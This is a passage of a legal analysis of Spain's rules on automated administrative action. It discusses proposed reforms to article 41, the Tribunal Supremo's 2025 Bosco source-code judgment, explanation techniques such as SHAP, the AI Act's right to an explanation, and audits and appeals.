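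| 2 | Requires the authority to name the bodies in charge of specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision, quality control and any audit, and the body that answers legal challenges | Requires a reasoned assessment before the system starts, and published specifications |
| 3 | None | Allows automated processing of personal data with legal or similarly significant effects, if the authority guarantees data protection rights |
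| 4 | None | Lets each administration set up a panel to hear complaints about automated actions |

The change to paragraph 1 mostly confirms what Cerrillo Martínez and Velasco think the law already allows. It still leaves out systems that advise officials. This gap is significant because Cerrillo Martínez says that authorities most commonly use AI to support a person's decision. In their discussion of Austria, he and Velasco also observe that partly automated decisions cause the greatest problems.

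The main reform, in paragraph 2, would require the authority to assess the degree of automation, the expected legal effects, and the impact on people's rights and on the general principles of Law 40/2015 before starting an automated action. The authority would also have to check the system against Spain's national standards for security and interoperability. The specifications would have to describe at least the system's design and operation, and the arrangements for transparency, supervision, control and accountability. The authority would publish all of this on its official website. The 2021 decree on electronic administration already requires much of this description, but the redraft would put the duty in a statute and add the reasoned assessment.

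An authority that had to write down its reasons might well drop a bad idea. But it would not have to measure the system's error rate, compare it with that of officials or check whether the errors fall on one group. It could therefore publish a careful assessment of rights and principles for a system that is wrong in one case out of five. The redraft also leaves out the settings in which the two authors expect AI to do badly.

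The working paper praises a standard bylaw by Localret, a consortium of Catalan local authorities, as truly innovative. The bylaw requires a council that wants to introduce an AI system to consider, among other criteria, the system's reliability, robustness and security, and whether people can supervise it effectively. If the proposal had included a similar line in paragraph 2, it would have brought Cerrillo's 2020 question into the law.

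The new paragraph 2 also omits the list of responsible bodies. If it replaced the current text as written, article 41 would no longer expressly require authorities to name those bodies. The required description of supervision and accountability might cover some of this, but the current wording is clearer, and the paper does not explain the omission.

Paragraph 3 addresses article 22 of the GDPR by giving authorities a general legal basis for automated decisions. This may not be enough, because the GDPR requires the authorising law itself to lay down suitable protective measures, and the redraft only refers back to the rights in data protection law. A court could question what the new paragraph adds. A safer version would list the measures, such as a right to have a person reconsider the decision.

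Under paragraph 4, people could take a complaint to the panel instead of filing an ordinary administrative appeal, and could still go to court afterwards. A panel that saw many complaints about the same program might notice a pattern that an official handling separate appeals would miss. Administrations would not have to create a panel.

The redraft contains no rule on discretion either. One reason may be that Ponce wrote the project book's chapter on discretionary powers and made a separate proposal there.

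None of the redraft appears to have become law, since Cerrillo Martínez still sets out article 41 in its existing form in 2026. The government has had opportunities to change the article, including a proposed law to reform the state administration, on which it consulted the public in June 2025. The consultation document, digital.gob.es' *Consulta pública previa sobre el anteproyecto de ley para la transformación* (2025), lists better use of data for AI among the law's aims, but not a reform of automated action.

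A year later the government sent parliament an AI bill, the *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). According to its preamble, state bodies would have to provide information about the AI systems they use, register them and appoint an AI delegate. The bill would amend the laws on tax, social security and elections, but it would not change article 41. The tax amendment would strengthen the confidentiality of the algorithms that the authorities use against fraud.

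## Explanation, audit and court review after the 2025 Bosco judgment

Keeping anti-fraud algorithms confidential makes it harder for cheats to avoid detection, but also harder for honest taxpayers to notice a mistake. Cerrillo Martínez's textbook chapter, like his 2020 teaching text, lists fear of evasion and technical complexity as causes of opacity. It also lists legal limits on disclosure, which protect interests such as public security, intellectual property and personal data, and ignorance of an algorithm's existence or how it works.

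These causes need different remedies. A court can set aside a legal limit, but it cannot make a neural network simple. Ignorance is easier to remedy, but it does a lot of harm while it lasts, because people who think an official read their file have no reason to ask about an algorithm. Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico (2025) observe in *La transparencia algorítmica* that authorities often fail to provide up-to-date information about their AI systems because they do not have it themselves.

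### Reasons and explanations

Someone who receives a refusal usually looks first at the statement of reasons, which can be brief. According to Cerrillo Martínez, an explanation goes further and is harder to give, because the authority has to show why the system reached that decision and, for example, which data it used.

If a letter tells an applicant that her household income exceeds the legal limit, that may be enough as a statement of reasons. An explanation would add that the program used a tax return from two years ago and counted the earnings of a son who has since moved out. She needs those details to know what to correct.

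Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico distinguish transparency from explainability. Transparency gives regulators and auditors information about how a system works, while explainability gives the affected person understandable reasons for one decision. An authority can provide one without the other. It might publish all its code without helping an applicant understand the decision, or explain each refusal clearly without letting outsiders see how the system treats other people.

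### What Bosco decided

The Spanish energy ministry introduced the program Bosco in November 2017 to check who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. The rules set the discount at 35% of the energy charge, or 50% for the most vulnerable, according to the Spanish Supreme Court's judgment in the case (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025). Many applicants must have an income below a limit that depends on household size and on circumstances such as disability. Large families and some pensioners qualify whatever their income.

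People apply to an electricity company, which enters their details in Bosco. The program checks them against official databases and reports whether the applicant meets the requirements or that it could not complete the check. The company must follow the result. When Bosco finds that someone does not qualify, it gives the company no reason. This protects the applicant's privacy but also leaves the applicant with no way to find out the reason.

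Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, reported two errors in Bosco, which denied widows the discount and required large families to give a consent that the rules did not call for. According to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, significant errors discovered in 2019 prevented eligible people from receiving aid.

It is not clear how many people lost money. According to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries received the discount, while the previous government had expected 2.5 million. But Civio also blamed the complicated application process and the lack of information about refusals, so this gap does not measure Bosco's error rate. The first court to hear the case called the allegation of errors unfounded, and the Tribunal Supremo made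 no finding of its own about them.

### Seven years of litigation

In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for Bosco's technical specification, test results and source code, but the ministry did not reply. In February 2019 Spain's Transparency Council ordered it to hand over everything except the code, which the Council considered protected by intellectual property. Civio received a functional analysis, which describes what the program does, and a set of test cases showing how it would respond to different kinds of applicant. Civio went to court for the code and lost in December 2021 and again on appeal in April 2024.

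The State's lawyers opposed disclosing the code on grounds of intellectual property and security. They argued that attackers could study it for weaknesses and reach sensitive data, such as tax records or a person's status as a victim of gender violence. They added that refused applicants did not need the code because they could prove that they met the legal requirements. That is a fair answer for applicants who know the rules and have the right papers, but it doesn't help people who assume that their refusal was correct, and it leaves the fault in the program.

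On 11 September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo overturned the earlier rulings and ordered the State to give Civio the code. It agreed with the government that Bosco was neither an administrative act nor a regulation, which gives no support to Boix's view of algorithms. It also accepted that intellectual property law protected the program. But it held that neither intellectual property nor security automatically blocks access, and that each must be weighed against the public interest in disclosure.

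Intellectual property counted for less here because the State had created Bosco for a public purpose and was not competing in a market. The court suggested that a confidentiality agreement could reduce any harm. It reasoned that disclosure increases the security risk for any program, so treating that risk as decisive would end all access to source code. Outside scrutiny can also uncover weaknesses for the authority to fix.

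The case for disclosing the code was that Bosco decided on a social right without giving reasons, and that automation multiplied the effect of any error. The court concluded that a functional description was not enough, because only the code would show exactly whether the program followed the law. It even treated the parameters behind the code as the reasons for an automated decision. This may help an auditor, but a refused applicant can do little with reasons written in a programming language.

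The court held that transparency may "on occasion" require access to code, and it weighed the facts of this case. The judgment therefore does not require public bodies to disclose the code of every algorithm they use. The result might be different for a supplier's commercial program or a fraud detector that people could learn to evade.

In his 2026 chapter, Cerrillo Martínez quotes the court as recognizing a principle of "algorithmic transparency", under which authorities must give citizens varying degrees of access to the main features of their algorithms or to the code. He treats algorithms as public information that authorities should supply on request. He does not discuss the errors Civio reported, although they are the part of the case that bears most directly on reliability.

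Wisner Glusko, in *The Impact of the Bosco Case*, calls the judgment a turning point, but little changed in practice at first. Civio reported in its review of 2025 that it still did not have the code at the end of the year. It had therefore found both errors without seeing the code, so other information can evidently reveal some mistakes, but access to the code would provide a way to check for more.

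### What source code can show

The court did not examine why Bosco refused widows, but a similar, hypothetical fault shows how reading the code could help. Suppose the rules let pensioners qualify through either their type of pension or a low income, but the program checks the pension first and rejects anyone who fails that test without checking their income. A lawyer and a programmer who compare the code with the rules can find the faulty line and work out, without any personal data, that it affects every low-income applicant with the wrong type of pension.

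In machine learning, by contrast, the code may contain only the instructions for training and running a model, while the model's criteria consist of thousands or even billions of numbers derived from data. Reading such code would not reveal, for example, that the model gives widows low scores. Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico therefore call access to the algorithm necessary but not sufficient. An investigator would also want the trained model, the data and many cases in which the right answer is known. "Necessary" may even be too strong, since an auditor who can run test cases through a model can find errors without reading its code.

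LIME and SHAP are two techniques for explaining a single result without the source code. LIME makes many small changes to a person's data, measures how the result changes, and fits a simple model of how the system behaves near that case. SHAP uses a method from game theory to calculate how much each piece of data contributed to the result.

An invented fraud score shows how SHAP works. The model gives an applicant 10 points with no information, 30 with only her income, 20 with only her address, and 60 with both. Income adds 20 points when it comes first (from 10 to 30) and 40 when it comes second (from 20 to 60), an average of 30. Address adds 10 or 30, an average of 20. The two averages add up to the full rise of 50 points.

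The applicant now knows that her address counted heavily, and she can argue that it should not have counted at all. But the calculation does not show whether the score is accurate. Cerrillo and Velasco write that SHAP's mathematical properties ensure that an explanation is neither biased nor arbitrary. This claim is too strong, because those properties only govern how the method divides up the score, and the result also depends on the starting point the analyst chooses. Cerrillo and Velasco do acknowledge that both methods are approximations, can be unstable when the data are closely correlated, and do not provide a full legal justification.

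### The May 2025 transparency proposal

In the same paper, four months before the Bosco judgment, Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico proposed adding transparency rules to Law 39/2015, on administrative procedure, and Law 40/2015. One of their models is French law, which requires authorities to tell people when an algorithm was used to decide their case.

| Proposed provision | What it would require | What it would let people check |
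|---|---|---|
| Law 39/2015, art. 53.1.j | Plain-language information for the parties about AI used in automated action | A citizen could check whether the system considers the right kinds of facts |
| Law 39/2015, art. 88.4 | A notice in each automated decision that it was automated, with its consequences and where to find the published description | A citizen could check whether there is an algorithm to question |
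| Law 40/2015, art. 40.3 | An online list of automated actions, with their rules, data, available appeals and any AI Act impact assessments | An auditor could compare the published rules with the law |
| Law 40/2015, art. 41 bis | AI systems designed so that people can trace and explain what they do | A judge could reconstruct how a system reached a contested decision |
| Law 40/2015, art. 41 tri | Specifications, training data and audit arrangements settled in an approval procedure, which must consider whether the authority can explain the results | An auditor or judge could compare the system in use with the one the authority approved |
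| Law 40/2015, art. 41 quater | A public register of the AI systems that authorities use | Anyone could check which systems exist, including those that only advise officials |

The proposal deals best with applicants' lack of information, since a refused applicant would learn that a machine had decided and where to read about it. But it would leave some gaps in Bosco's case. Bosco is a program that applies written rules, so it would belong on the list in article 40.3 but probably not in the register, and the right to plain-language information would not cover it. The notice under article 88.4 would appear in an administrative resolution, whereas applicants for the discount hear from an electricity company.

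More surprisingly, no provision expressly entitles people to know why a system decided their own case as it did, although Article 53.1.j would give them information about how the system works. Article 41 bis would require authorities to use systems they can explain, but it does not specify who can demand the explanation. Authorities would not have to publish error rates or test results, even though the Transparency Council ordered the ministry to give Civio the test results for Bosco in 2019.

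### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act comes closer to an individual right. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

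Unlike article 53.1.j of the Spanish proposal, article 86 covers systems that only advise. If an official refuses a benefit after seeing a fraud score, the applicant can ask what part the score played. Cerrillo's idea of an explanation would include the data behind the score, but the article does not expressly require the authority to disclose it. EU or national law can also restrict the right to an explanation. Because the rules on high-risk systems have been delayed, it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on article 86 before December 2027.

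It would not help an applicant whom Bosco wrongly refused, because Bosco is probably not AI under the Act. The GDPR is more useful. As the Tribunal Supremo noted, the Spanish Data Protection Agency decided in November 2024 that Bosco makes automated decisions within the meaning of article 22. The people affected can therefore ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, which would help a single refused applicant more than the source code would. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice held, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that this information must be an intelligible account of how the system used the person's data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

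### Audits and impact assessments

A right to an explanation helps only people who use it, but an audit can also find errors that nobody has complained about. Cerrillo Martínez writes that human supervision is needed to guarantee the reliability (*fiabilidad*) of results and the lawful use of AI, and he counts audits as one form of it.

To audit Bosco, someone could invent a few hundred applicants, ask lawyers to work out from the rules who qualifies, and compare their answers with the program's. The ministry had its own test cases, which helped persuade the first court that Bosco worked. But if the people who wrote the tests misread the rules in the same way as the programmers, the program will pass and keep refusing eligible applicants. An auditor should work from the law rather than the ministry's specification.

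In an impact assessment, the authority considers, before using a system, whom it might harm and what to do if that happens. Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies to assess the effects of most high-risk systems on fundamental rights. The authority could predict from such an assessment that a wrongly refused household might struggle to heat its home, but it would need a test to discover that the program refuses widows. A judge or auditor can later use the assessment to compare the harms the authority expected with the complaints it received.

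### The supervisory agency

Audits also affect how much access outsiders need. In a 2021 decision on a pension algorithm, which Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico quote, the Transparency Council reasoned that access to the algorithm was the only effective remedy until independent audits or supervisory bodies offered equivalent guarantees. This was a change from its 2019 decision on Bosco. Madrid's city council also traces how the Transparency Council's position evolved (Ayuntamiento de Madrid, 2025). The Tribunal Supremo argued similarly in 2025, observing that no independent authorities existed to guarantee that such programs worked correctly.

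Spain did have an AI supervisory agency by then. A law of December 2021 created it, and its 2023 statute provides for full organisational and functional independence. Cerrillo Martínez presents it as a response to individual authorities' limited knowledge and resources. The court's remark may still be right about Bosco, because the agency supervises AI and Bosco probably isn't AI. If Cerrillo and Velasco are right that Spanish authorities mostly automate with written rules, many of the programs now in use may have no specialised supervisor. Cerrillo describes the agency's legal foundations but cites no inspection or error it has found, so his account does not show that it makes decisions more reliable.

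### Appeals and courts

People can challenge most automated decisions as they would any other, but Cerrillo Martínez warns that appeal bodies and judges will need the knowledge to assess the results of algorithms properly.

The Bosco case partly supports Cerrillo's view. The lower courts relied heavily on a security report by the head of the unit that ran the program. The first court also took the ministry's functional analysis and test cases as evidence that Bosco worked correctly, and a judge with more technical knowledge might have asked who had checked them against the law. But the Tribunal Supremo reversed the result without correcting the technical findings, which it had no power to review in this kind of appeal. It found that the lower courts had failed to weigh the competing interests, which is ordinary legal work. Judges can also call on experts, provided the judges know enough to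 question them.

Time may be the bigger obstacle, since Civio waited seven years for a ruling on access. Few households would go to court over a discount on an electricity bill. Applicants who disagree with a Bosco decision complain to consumer services, and the court thought that the lack of reasons could make those complaints less effective.

A successful complaint usually corrects only one case. To correct the error fully, the authority must repair the program and find everyone it wrongly refused. Article 109 of Law 39/2015 already allows authorities, within limits, to revoke their own unfavourable decisions without an appeal. But article 41 does not require an authority that discovers a fault to run its old cases again, and neither would the changes Cerrillo and Velasco propose.
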